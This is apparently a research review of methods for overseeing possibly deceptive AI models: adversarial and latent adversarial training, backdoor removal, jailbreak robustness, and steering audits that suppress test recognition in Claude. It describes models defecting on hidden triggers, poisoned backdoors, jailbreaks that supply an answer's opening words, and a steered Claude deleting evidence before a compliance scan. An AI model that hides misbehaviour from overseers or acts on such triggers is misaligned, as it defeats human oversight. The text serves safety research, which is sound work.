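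For example, if a model needs at least 1,001 training steps after a trusted version before it could fool an overseer built from that version, the developers can inspect after 1,000. If they find a problem, they search the saved versions by halves. They check the one from step 500, then step 250 or 750, and so on, and find where the problem began in about ten checks. They then go back to the version just before it and retrain in a way that avoids the problem. (This kind of search assumes that a problem, once it appears, is still there in later versions.)

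The safe interval is the number of steps before the model can pass for acceptable when it isn't. The model may become unacceptable much sooner, which makes the scheme possible by giving the overseer time to notice. Myopia would help for the same reason. Before a model can become deceptive, it has to start optimizing for what happens after its current answer, and an overseer might detect that change while the model still has no incentive to hide it.

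Hubinger argued that developers have already lost once they have to determine whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive. A critic thought this was probably false unless the model is much smarter than its overseer. The critic argued that an overseer trained end to end to detect deception should become very good at it, and that fixed transparency tools might only hinder it. Such an overseer would presumably need many deceptive models to learn from. Hubinger's plan avoids that need but depends on knowing the safe interval, which nobody has shown how to measure.

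### What the overseer has to be able to do

Suppose the recursion problem is solved and the overseer is trying to do the right thing. Let ε be the highest probability of failure in deployment that the developers will tolerate, such as one in a million. Hubinger gives four conditions for the oversight to work.

First, the overseer must be right whenever it thinks the probability of failure is below ε. This requires a good understanding of what counts as unacceptable, of the situations the assistant will meet, and of what the assistant would do in situations nobody can produce. But the overseer can remain unsure about most descriptions, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep the total estimate above ε. It also needs to consider only conditions the assistant can detect, since a condition the assistant can't detect presumably doesn't change its behavior. An overseer with all of the assistant's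 knowledge should know about the detectable conditions.

Second, if a model's probability of failure is above ε, there must be a description that would convince the overseer of this. Third, the adversary must be able to find such a description without much difficulty. Both conditions are easier to meet than they look, because the overseer can start out suspicious. It only has to avoid being persuaded that a bad assistant is good, and doesn't have to prove that the assistant is bad. If part of the network is unreadable, the adversary can propose any failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

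Fourth, there must be a good model that is not too hard to find, and the overseer must be confident that the model's probability of failure is below ε. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. An overseer that put every model's probability of failure at about 50% would satisfy the other three conditions, since it would never wrongly approve a model and any description would be enough for it to reject one. But it would also reject every good model, leaving the developers with nothing to deploy.

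For the assistant, the fourth condition means that someone has to rule out hidden exceptions. An overseer might trace how the word "stop" leads to the end of the job through nearly all of the network, but the small part it can't explain might contain a check for a supplier's signature. That possibility is enough to withhold approval, but to bring the estimate down to one in a million, the overseer has to show that the unexplained part contains no such exception. The assistant also has to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap to train as one that nobody can verify, or developers will be tempted to use the unverifiable one. An acceptable assistant should at least be willing to help with the inspection, though its willingness doesn't make its weights easier to read.

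Hubinger concludes from this that the overseer must know more about the model than the model does, at least on the questions that matter for oversight. Those questions are mostly about the model's internal structure, which one might expect the model to know better than the overseer.

### Making a model that an overseer can read

Hubinger considers three sources of transparency and expects to need some combination of them. Developers can inspect a model after training, which leaves the training process alone but requires tools that work on whatever network it produces. They can also reward the model during training for being easy to read, which could move it toward a form the tools can handle. Or, before training, they can choose a network layout, or architecture, that keeps different functions in different places.

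One plan combines architecture, inspection and training. The architecture gives the assistant separate parts for its picture of the world, its search over plans and its objective. Inspection checks that knowledge about the world stays only in its own part, and training rewards the assistant for keeping the parts separate. The overseer could then read the objective directly and would only have to show that the other parts are value-neutral, meaning that they don't favor one set of goals over another.

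The plan assumes that the most capable models are coherent optimizers that divide into a world model, a search and an objective. One reader doubted this, since there may be many ways to think intelligently that don't divide this way. Hubinger's alternative is to train a model that only predicts, with no objective, and have a person use its knowledge to choose actions. But accurate prediction may itself require search. Another reader suggested that a sufficiently powerful model predicting Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new iPhone might try to solve an engineering problem itself, to judge whether Apple's engineers had solved it.

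Extracting only the model's beliefs about the world would still be valuable. If the developers could read what the assistant believes about the differences between testing and use, they could deploy it only where it can't distinguish the two. Conditional defection would then be impossible, and the formula n/(m + n) would apply again. This guarantee is weaker than the developers wanted, and they would still have to deal with the other hard cases.

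### Does a malign failure have to use trained machinery?

Christiano is optimistic about looking inside models mainly because he thinks a malign failure must use abilities the model exercised in training. This claim is about models trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, which makes small changes to the weights to improve the score. If it is true, overseers can look for the parts of the model that would cause a malign failure while it processes ordinary training data, instead of analyzing the network in the abstract.

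Christiano illustrates this with a story in which aliens simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians, then take some humans out of the simulation to solve alien problems. The humans solve every problem faithfully, and after a few generations of selection the aliens may conclude that they always will. But the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens couldn't learn this from the answers, but they could if they were able to look inside the humans' heads.

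We can test the claim on an assistant that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before defying its operator. It needs to recognize the factors, find its way around the company's machines, and have something that connects the two abilities. It already finds its way around those machines every day. If it is watching for the factors, it also has to check its input for them during training, even though the answer is always no. The connection is harder to explain. If the factors never appeared in training, a fixed link from "factors found" to "ignore the operator" never affected the score, so gradient descent was not pushed to build it. Developers also often use regularization, which penalizes unnecessary complexity and would tend to wear such a link away.

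A more plausible assistant has a goal instead of a fixed link, and in each situation it checks whether it could safely pursue that goal. It would run this check in every test, and the overseer could look for it there. So the claim seems right for a deceptive planner that gradient descent produced, and it is useful.

It gives much less help with deciding whether what the overseer finds is dangerous. A general planner can plan a backup or an escape, so seeing it at work in training is only weak evidence about whether it is dangerous. An assistant can also pick up a new skill during a job, for example from a manual it reads, in which case training exercised its ability to learn but not the skill itself. Someone who edits the weights directly or adds examples to the training data can build a fixed link that ordinary training would not. Poisoned examples would exercise the link in training, but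 an overseer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned could easily miss it. The question for a natural inner optimizer is therefore whether anyone can recognize the dangerous thought among all the others.

A critic of Christiano described a model that devotes 99% of its thinking to being helpful and 1% to checking whether it could safely turn on its operators. The critic argued that there are so many ways to hide the 1% that an overseer would have to understand the network completely to find it. Christiano disagreed, arguing that if the model is working to hide the thought, the overseer can look for that work instead, so the overseer is up against gradient descent rather than an intelligent opponent. The bad thinking also has to be tied to the computation that produces good performance, because gradient descent only strengthens what helps on the training data. The critic suggested that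 gradient descent might simply select a model that spends all of its thinking on the task. Christiano thought this wasn't enough to make bad behavior unlikely, but that transparency tools and adversarial training could take advantage of it. Neither had experimental evidence, and Christiano called the whole subject "extremely subtle".

### Training away the failures the tools can see

The obvious response to finding a dangerous thought is to penalize it and keep training. A reader of Hubinger's post objected that this might produce a model that only appears acceptable to the overseer, which would make its bad behavior harder to detect.

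Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a bad model, and a tool flags 90 of the bad models and none of the good ones. If the developers discard every flagged model, 10 bad models remain among 910, or about 1.1%. If they instead train each flagged model until the flag disappears, the training might remove the fault in half of the 90 and only hide it in the other half. Then 55 of the 1,000 models would be bad, or 5.5%. That is better than the original 10%, but the tool would flag none of the 55, so the developers could no longer use it to distinguish bad models from good ones.

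Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer's test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing in the model is trying to fool the test, so the developers face ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training signal instead of what the signal should measure. Hubinger thought that problem was solvable. He may be right that the model has no intent to deceive at that stage, but the 45 hidden faults in the example don't depend on intent, because gradient descent can remove the faults a tool detects and leave the rest.

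Christiano also warned that many rounds of selection might weed out exactly the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers should train on potentially catastrophic failures only if they have a great deal of faith in their methods. Otherwise, they should treat a single such failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, similarly says that developers could use lie detectors to help build aligned AI models, not just to monitor finished ones, to the extent that the detectors remain reliable under optimization pressure.

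### Giving the adversary an advantage

Even with good tools, proposing a bad situation is harder than recognizing one, and Christiano accepted that the adversary needs some advantage to make up for this. If a bad input exists, the adversary must be much more likely to find it during training than the model is to meet it in use, though it doesn't have to find every bad input. How much more likely depends on how strongly training tends to produce bad behavior.

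The adversary could share the model's weights or activations, which would let it search for occasions to defect using whatever the model uses to think about them. It could also work backward through the network from a bad output. Developers could make the adversary's task easier by requiring it only to find an input on which the model thinks anything remotely suspicious, whether or not the model goes on to act. In another version, the adversary starts the model on a malicious scheme and wins if the model doesn't shut the scheme down immediately. To pass this test, a model that is waiting for a chance to defect would have to abandon a scheme that was already working.

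The adversary could also edit the model's activations directly to turn on the signal that normally follows when the assistant detects a trigger. It would then not need to come up with the trigger.

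## Training against perturbed activations

In latent adversarial training, an adversary edits the assistant's activations ("latent" means hidden inside the network) partway through a computation, and the developers train the assistant to obey instructions to stop anyway. The network runs on the altered activations, so the developers can see what it does and don't have to judge a hypothetical case the way the overseer of written descriptions does.

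Researchers had been perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers since at least 2018, mostly to protect them against small changes to the pixels. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed the technique as a form of relaxed adversarial training. The network being trained is called the Agent. An adversary called the Surgeon sees the Agent's activations and looks for changes, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that make the Agent perform badly. Jermyn compared these changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can activate the idea of hurting someone while the Agent processes a harmless input, and training teaches the Agent not to act on that idea. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, because a capable network in that role might have its own goal and train the Agent to share it.

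### One step of training

A network computes in stages, called layers, and the adversary works between two of them. Let f be the layers before that point and g the layers after it, so that an input x produces activations f(x) and then an output g(f(x)). Let y be the output the developers want, and let the loss L be a number that grows as the actual output gets worse. The adversary adds a list of changes, δ, to the activations. The size of δ, written ‖δ‖, may not exceed a limit ε. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve:

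min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The adversary solves the problem in brackets by finding the allowed change that does the most damage on input i. The developers solve the outer problem by finding weights that keep the total damage small.

Suppose the input is an instruction to stop. The procedure runs the early layers and records the activations. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each activation, and moves the activations slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. If the size of the total change, δ, exceeds ε, the procedure shrinks it back to the limit. After several such moves, it holds δ fixed, runs the later layers on the altered activations, and adjusts the weights so that the assistant is more likely to stop. The next input gets a new δ. Developers usually mix in ordinary, unperturbed examples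 so the network keeps its other skills.

The adversary described so far is untargeted, since it only pushes the network away from the right answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this kind. Against the assistant it might produce nothing worse than gibberish, which is a benign failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aimed the adversary at a particular bad output, such as continuing the job. In their basic version the network's loss under attack is:

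−log P(good output) − log(1 − P(bad output))

The adversary minimizes the same expression with "good" and "bad" exchanged. If a perturbation leaves the assistant with a 20% chance of stopping and a 70% chance of continuing, the loss is about 2.8 with natural logarithms. If training raises the chance of stopping to 90% and lowers the chance of continuing to 5%, the loss falls to about 0.16.

### What the adversary may change

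An adversary that can change any activation by any amount can always make the network fail. For example, it can make a language model print the word "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations toward that word, whatever the earlier layers compute. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. As with pseudo-inputs, the adversary needs enough freedom to find real faults but not so much that even a sound network fails.

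A reader of Jermyn's post pointed out a problem with limiting each change separately. Suppose one activation in the assistant is near 0 on ordinary inputs and jumps to 50 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear. A Surgeon that can move any activation by at most 5 can't produce this jump directly. It would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into this one, which could amount to forging the factors, the problem the method was supposed to avoid. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones.

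The experiments do use a total budget. They mostly measure δ by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is ordinary distance extended to thousands of dimensions, so the allowed activations form a ball of radius ε around the original ones. A radius of 50 is enough to flip the switch, but it is also enough to move 2,500 other activations by 1 each, which might wreck any network.

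Another reader objected that changing an inner state selectively is no easier than finding a bad input. For language models, the objection looks wrong about the amount of computation needed. Text comes in separate units that a search has to swap one at a time, while activations vary continuously, so the adversary can follow the gradient. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which trains on attacks written in text. But the objection does give reason to doubt that the Surgeon will find the *right* change. The gradient leads to a change that makes the network fail, and nothing ensures that a real trigger would cause the same change.

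Theory also doesn't determine which layers to perturb or by how much. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and got their best results in language models from fairly early ones, such as the fourth of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four layers spaced through the network, each with its own size limit chosen by trial. Casper and colleagues also kept the perturbed activations within the range seen on ordinary inputs, so that the adversary wouldn't produce irrelevant ones. They found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret and knew of no principled way to choose it.

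### Attacks that the training never used

Casper and colleagues wanted protection against failures that developers have not foreseen. In each experiment they first trained a network on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors. They then trained it further on clean data, which contained no triggers, in three ways: with an adversary perturbing the input, with an adversary perturbing the activations, and with random changes to the activations as a control. (For text, the adversary at the input perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words.)

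Latent training did best on images. The network was ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each of its backdoors was triggered by a small patch or a natural feature of the image. Casper and colleagues also tested the network against 18 kinds of attack that the training hadn't used. Latent training produced the best network for every balance between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. On a combined measure of the two, the improvement over input-space training was 68% greater for the unseen attacks and for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% greater for backdoors with natural triggers.

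The difference nearly disappeared on text classification. This experiment used Redwood's stories with and without injuries, and tested the classifiers on attacks handwritten by Redwood's contractors. By the same measure, latent training did better by 1.1% on the contractors' attacks and 1.0% on the backdoors.

The third network was Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its backdoors made it respond to certain triggers with memorized nonsense, such as writing "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" after the word "charlie". Casper and colleagues ran the experiment twice with the same eight backdoors but a different set of clean conversations each time. Latent training removed the backdoors better than input-space training with one set and worse with the other. The clean conversations were unrelated to the triggers, so a developer would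 have had no obvious way to predict which method would work better.

Most versions of the image classifier trained against small pixel changes became more vulnerable to the unseen attacks. In the language model, all three methods, even the random changes, sometimes entrenched the backdoors, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Developers who didn't know the triggers would not see either problem in their own results, which would show the network growing more robust to the attacks used in training.

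### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues obtained a much stronger result by giving the adversary a specific target. They used five language models that others had built for a competition, each with a backdoor that made it give harmful help when a secret keyword appeared. They assumed that developers know roughly what the bad behavior looks like but not the keyword. Using examples from a separate collection of conversations, they trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. They did this with and without an adversary that perturbed activations at four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer.

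To score the results they used a second model that rates answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the averages for four of the five backdoors:

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | Latent training, with trigger | Latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
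| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Ordinary training helped only partly, and it did almost nothing for the last trigger in the table. Latent training raised every score to zero or above, and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the problem raised by "Sleeper Agents", where a backdoor survived adversarial training.

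The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because the trigger still lowered the safety score in all four models after latent training, by between 1.1 and 3.9 points. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the gap had been about 8 points before training, so roughly half of the trigger's effect remained. Some of this might come from having odd text in the prompt, but a developer couldn't assume so. Success with these models also may not carry over to others. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested other methods that need no trigger, though not latent adversarial training. One of these methods cut the average success rate of six backdoors from about 99% to 5% in a Gemma model, but only to 63% in a Qwen model of similar size.

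The setup suits the assistant fairly well, because its developers can name the bad behavior (continuing after an instruction to stop) even though they can't name the trigger. It works badly when developers don't know what a model would do if it defected, because they have no specific bad output to target. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it has learned to refuse. Against most jailbreaks, untargeted training protected the model about as well as targeted training, or slightly worse. It did much worse against two kinds, including one in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

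Training with targeted perturbations made Llama-3-8B more resistant to jailbreaks. Attacks that supplied the start of the answer succeeded 49% of the time before extra training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with perturbed activations and embeddings. The perturbed training lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The team still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented the request as a question about a history lesson.

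### Suppressed or removed

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that perturbing the activations would remove the mechanisms behind a bad behavior, since ordinary training often only suppresses the behavior. They consider this hope supported but not confirmed by their results. In one test, they trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it on two examples of the forbidden material up to 20 times. The model regained on average 75% of what it had lost when the first stage didn't include latent training, compared with 60% when it did, so much of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

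Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how the training changes a model internally. Earlier work had found that a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. Anyone who can edit the activations can remove that direction and get the model to answer most of these requests. Abbas and colleagues expected latent training to spread refusal over many directions, making it harder to remove.

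They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with perturbed activations at the fourth layer. In each, they measured how activations differed between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Training with perturbed activations had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in that model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the model trained with perturbed embeddings.

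Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The model trained with perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of them, the original model refused 20%, and the model with latent training refused 17%. The margins of error for the last two figures overlap, so latent training may not have made the model worse than the original, but it clearly didn't help against this attack. The direction taken from the latently trained model was also the most effective at breaking the other two models.

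Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, found a similar split in Llama-3-8B. The original model complied with 93% of harmful requests when made to begin its answer with the word "Here", while a version with latent adversarial training complied with none. But when Mishra and colleagues pushed the activations away from refusal throughout the computation, the adversarially trained version complied with 91%, compared with 99% for the original. By Casper's standard this isn't a failure, since nobody using the assistant through its ordinary interface can edit its activations. It does show that robustness to perturbations of the kind and size used in training is little evidence of robustness to others.

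### Larger models and deceptive ones

Jermyn mainly targeted deceptive models, and he thought the method had to start early. He suspected that deception begins as a simple circuit that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. A Surgeon that finds the switch can flip it during training, which exposes the fault in the loss so that developers can train it away. Jermyn thought it would be too late once a model had made its workings hard to read. As one reader noted, this approach assumes that a model becomes a little deceptive before it becomes very deceptive. Jermyn also agreed with another reader that training might only hide such circuits from the Surgeon, a risk shared by other tools that developers train against.

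The experiments don't test this plan. Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues started from networks that had finished their main training, and they or others had planted the backdoors. A backdoor that links a keyword to a kind of answer is also much simpler than a planner that decides when to defect.

Work in 2026 has mostly applied the method to new purposes or reduced the compute it needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) used 66 statements about personality traits instead of examples of harm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduced compute by calculating the attack on a pruned copy of the network. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used latent training to keep three models from leaking information, with eight gradient steps per attack and a radius of 2. Those models had 7 to 9 billion parameters,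 which is small by current standards.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared defenses, including latent adversarial training, on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. On three of them, latent adversarial training achieved higher safety scores than their own method, which edits activations while the model is in use. On the fourth, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced the model's general usefulness much more. None of these studies used a model that was trying to deceive its trainers, so it is still unknown whether latent adversarial training works on such a model.

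### A network with two activations

Even if latent training leaves the adversary unable to find any perturbation that makes the assistant misbehave, this doesn't guarantee that it will always behave well. A very small network shows why. The layer that the adversary edits has two activations, *a* and *b*. An ordinary instruction to stop produces the point (3, 0), and a request to carry on produces (0, 0). The later layers make the assistant stop whenever *a* is above 2, unless *b* is above 4, in which case it keeps working. Only the factors of RSA-2048 push *b* that high, and an instruction to stop that includes them produces (3, 5).

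The adversary may move the point (3, 0) by at most 2, so it can reach any point in a disc of radius 2. The loss rises as *a* falls and doesn't depend on *b* as long as *b* is below 4, so the gradient leads to (1, 0), where the assistant keeps working. Training lowers the threshold on *a* from 2 to 0.9. Since *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 2 throughout the disc, the assistant now stops at every point in it. When someone later publishes the factors, the activations move to (3, 5), a distance of 5 from the ordinary instruction, and the assistant ignores its operator as it would have before training.

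A larger disc doesn't solve the problem. The radius has to exceed 4 before the adversary can reach the exception. But at a radius of 3 the disc already includes (0, 0), where the assistant is supposed to carry on, so training would demand two opposite behaviors at the same point. An ellipse that was long in the direction of *b* and short in the direction of *a* would work, but the developers would have to know which direction to stretch. A natural choice is to allow more change in directions where the activations vary more on ordinary inputs. Here that would make things worse, because *b* hardly varies until the factors appear. (Casper and colleagues tried this kind of scaling and found no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a version of it when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.)

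Even when the ball contains the failure, the search may miss it. With a radius of 5, the gradient at (3, 0) points along *a*, so the adversary moves to (−2, 0) and never changes *b*. It could start from random points instead, since about 5% of the larger disc has *b* above 4. But in a 1,000-dimensional ball, the corresponding share is less than one part in 10²⁰⁰. Real networks are seldom perfectly flat in the direction that matters, and a slight slope may be enough to guide the search. A sharp switch gives the search no slope to follow until it flips, and a cryptographic trigger would tend to behave this way.

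The remaining difficulty is that the change needed to pass can cause errors on other requests. Suppose two such requests, neither of them an instruction to stop the job, produce (1.5, 2) and (1.5, −2). The original threshold of 2 handled both correctly, but with the new threshold of 0.9 the assistant stops the job in both cases. Training did not directly require this, because both points lie outside the original disc of radius 2. But it did require the assistant to stop at points between them, such as (1.5, 0), which perhaps no real input produces. Any straight boundary that puts both requests on the "carry on" side puts (1.5, 0) there too. A network that could bend the boundary around the disc would get everything right, but it would use some of its capacity on situations that never arise. This may be part of the reason that latent training tends to lower scores on general tests.

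### States that no prompt produces

In real language models, nearly all points in the ball are activations that no prompt produces. A model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many prompts, because each is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each prompt produces one set of activations, while the ball contains a continuum of points. Mishra and colleagues proved a stronger result about steering, which adds the same vector to the activations at every position. Under mild assumptions about the network, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations.

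A safety argument doesn't need an exact match, since a network will probably behave much the same at two very close points. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close real prompts can come to steered states, but their experiments on three models of up to about a billion parameters suggest that the distance can be large. When they searched for the prompt whose activations were nearest to a steered state, they usually got back the original prompt, which didn't produce the steered behavior. In those cases, steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them near those of another.

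They also compared steering with a text jailbreak. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a harmful request preceded by up to 64 examples of a model answering other harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, just as it did under steering. But its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The prompts and the steering led to the same bad behavior through different internal states. Training against the states that an adversary finds by editing activations could therefore leave intact those that real inputs produce.

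## Editing internal states to reveal behavior that tests do not show

Developers can also edit a model's activations without training it on the result, as a way to audit how it would behave in circumstances that a test can't reproduce. For example, a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. To check for this, auditors look for whatever in the activations distinguishes a test from real use, push it toward "real use", and run their tests again.

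Relaxed adversarial training would treat "the model believes it is deployed" as a pseudo-input, α. To create that belief with an ordinary prompt, someone would have to invent a situation with no detectable flaw, down to the emails and file names. An auditor who edits activations only has to know how the model represents the belief. This pseudo-input is also much more probable than the factors of RSA-2048. Once the assistant is working for the company, it will presumably take most of its inputs to be real, so P(α) will be close to 1 and the overall probability of failure will be close to P(fail | α).

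### Computing the direction

A steering vector is a direction in a network's activations that someone adds to them while the network runs. Auditors usually compute it from pairs of prompts that differ only in the idea they want to isolate. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that contrast phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Let a(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of prompt x. Let xᵢ⁺ be the real-use prompt in pair i and xᵢ⁻ the test prompt. The vector is the average difference over the n pairs:

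v = (1/n) · Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

An activation that responds only to what the two prompts share, such as their language, adds nothing to v. If another activation averages 4 on the real-use prompts and 1 on the test prompts, its entry in v is 3. Heidari and colleagues rescaled v to the typical length of the activations at its layer, multiplied it by a strength between −1 and 1, and added it to those activations. At a strength of 0.2, the added vector is a fifth of that typical length. Adding too much breaks the model, and Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some combinations of strength and layer.

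The position in the text where auditors read the activations also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 204 contrasting prompts that made the model choose an answer about its situation. A fixed position often held only padding or the end-of-text marker, so the study read activations at the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude

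Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an audit of this kind. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios with a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic picked 14 vectors that might represent this recognition and suppressed them one at a time by steering in the opposite direction. Four came from contrasting prompts, such as one describing the assistant as "undergoing testing" and another describing it as "having a conversation with a user". The other ten were features, which are directions that a second network found as recurring components of the model's activations.

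Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and in 8–9% at most. In one scenario, company emails show that the AI has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but during a maintenance window the AI could delete the evidence without leaving a log entry. The unedited model refused to delete anything, without mentioning a test. With the "undergoing testing" vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its original refusal may therefore have depended partly on an unstated recognition that it was being tested.

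As a control, Anthropic steered along ten randomly chosen features, matched in size to the other features. These reduced the mentions of tests by less, and the model never misbehaved. This is evidence against the explanation that strong steering in any direction causes misbehavior. But if one random feature in ten did cause misbehavior, a sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. Anthropic also did not match the random features in size to the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. The deleted files came from steering with a contrast vector, so that example has no control of equal size.

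The effect depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unedited model always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved, and suppressing its recognition of the test raised misbehavior to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, the unedited model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and misbehavior stayed at zero under every edit. A null result could mean that the good behavior doesn't depend on recognizing a test, or that the edit failed to remove the recognition. The number of scenarios also limits what can be concluded, since zero failures in 100 scenarios rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Editing can make a test informative even if a deceptive model would otherwise have recognized it, but auditors still need as many tests as before.

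Anthropic also looked for the effect in unedited behavior. It took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the suspected features predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features affect the model's ordinary behavior but explain little of it.

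In longer audits, where another AI model played out 50 scenarios with Claude, some edits increased misbehavior by more than edits to random features did. When a feature for "fake or suspicious content" was suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. But the additional misbehavior consisted of going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. Anthropic did not see the model pursue misaligned goals of its own unprompted, as a deceptively aligned inner optimizer would be expected to do if it thought it was safe to act. The dependence on test recognition does not require deception either, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

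Anthropic has continued these audits on later models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also suppressed Claude Mythos's representations of being evaluated. For Claude Opus 4.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases in some misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but so far this has had "only modest behavioral effects".

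### When the edit causes the misbehavior

Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or representing a request as a possible test might be one of the ways it recognizes misuse, in which case it would represent real attempts the same way. The edit would then have disabled a working safeguard and revealed nothing about deployment. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to check whether the same representation is active when real users attempt misuse.

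The same doubt would arise if the edited assistant ignored an instruction to stop. It might do this whenever it believes the situation is real, or the edit might have garbled the instruction. Steering also put the previous section's language models into internal states that no prompt produces, so a failure under steering doesn't by itself show what would happen in normal use. Anthropic noticed that the edited Claude deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when the unedited model misbehaves. The edit may have degraded its reasoning, or made it take every available action.

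A vector can also represent more than its label suggests. If it mixed "this is a test" with "behave ethically", suppressing it would suppress both. Anthropic considered this unlikely because its contrasting prompts don't refer to good or bad behavior, but could not rule it out. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering can itself make a model misaligned. Vectors unrelated to testing can also have large effects. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while steering toward frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Steering with random vectors probably wouldn't reveal such effects, so auditors should also try vectors of equal size that represent meaningful concepts unrelated to tests.

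The need for such controls is clear in an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They trained a simple classifier to recognize when a model was reasoning about being tested. Then they added the classifier's direction to the 800 rows of the model's weights most aligned with it, or subtracted it from them. They gave three models harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University, and counted how often each model carried them out:

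| Model | Unedited | Edited toward "not a test" | Edited toward "a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

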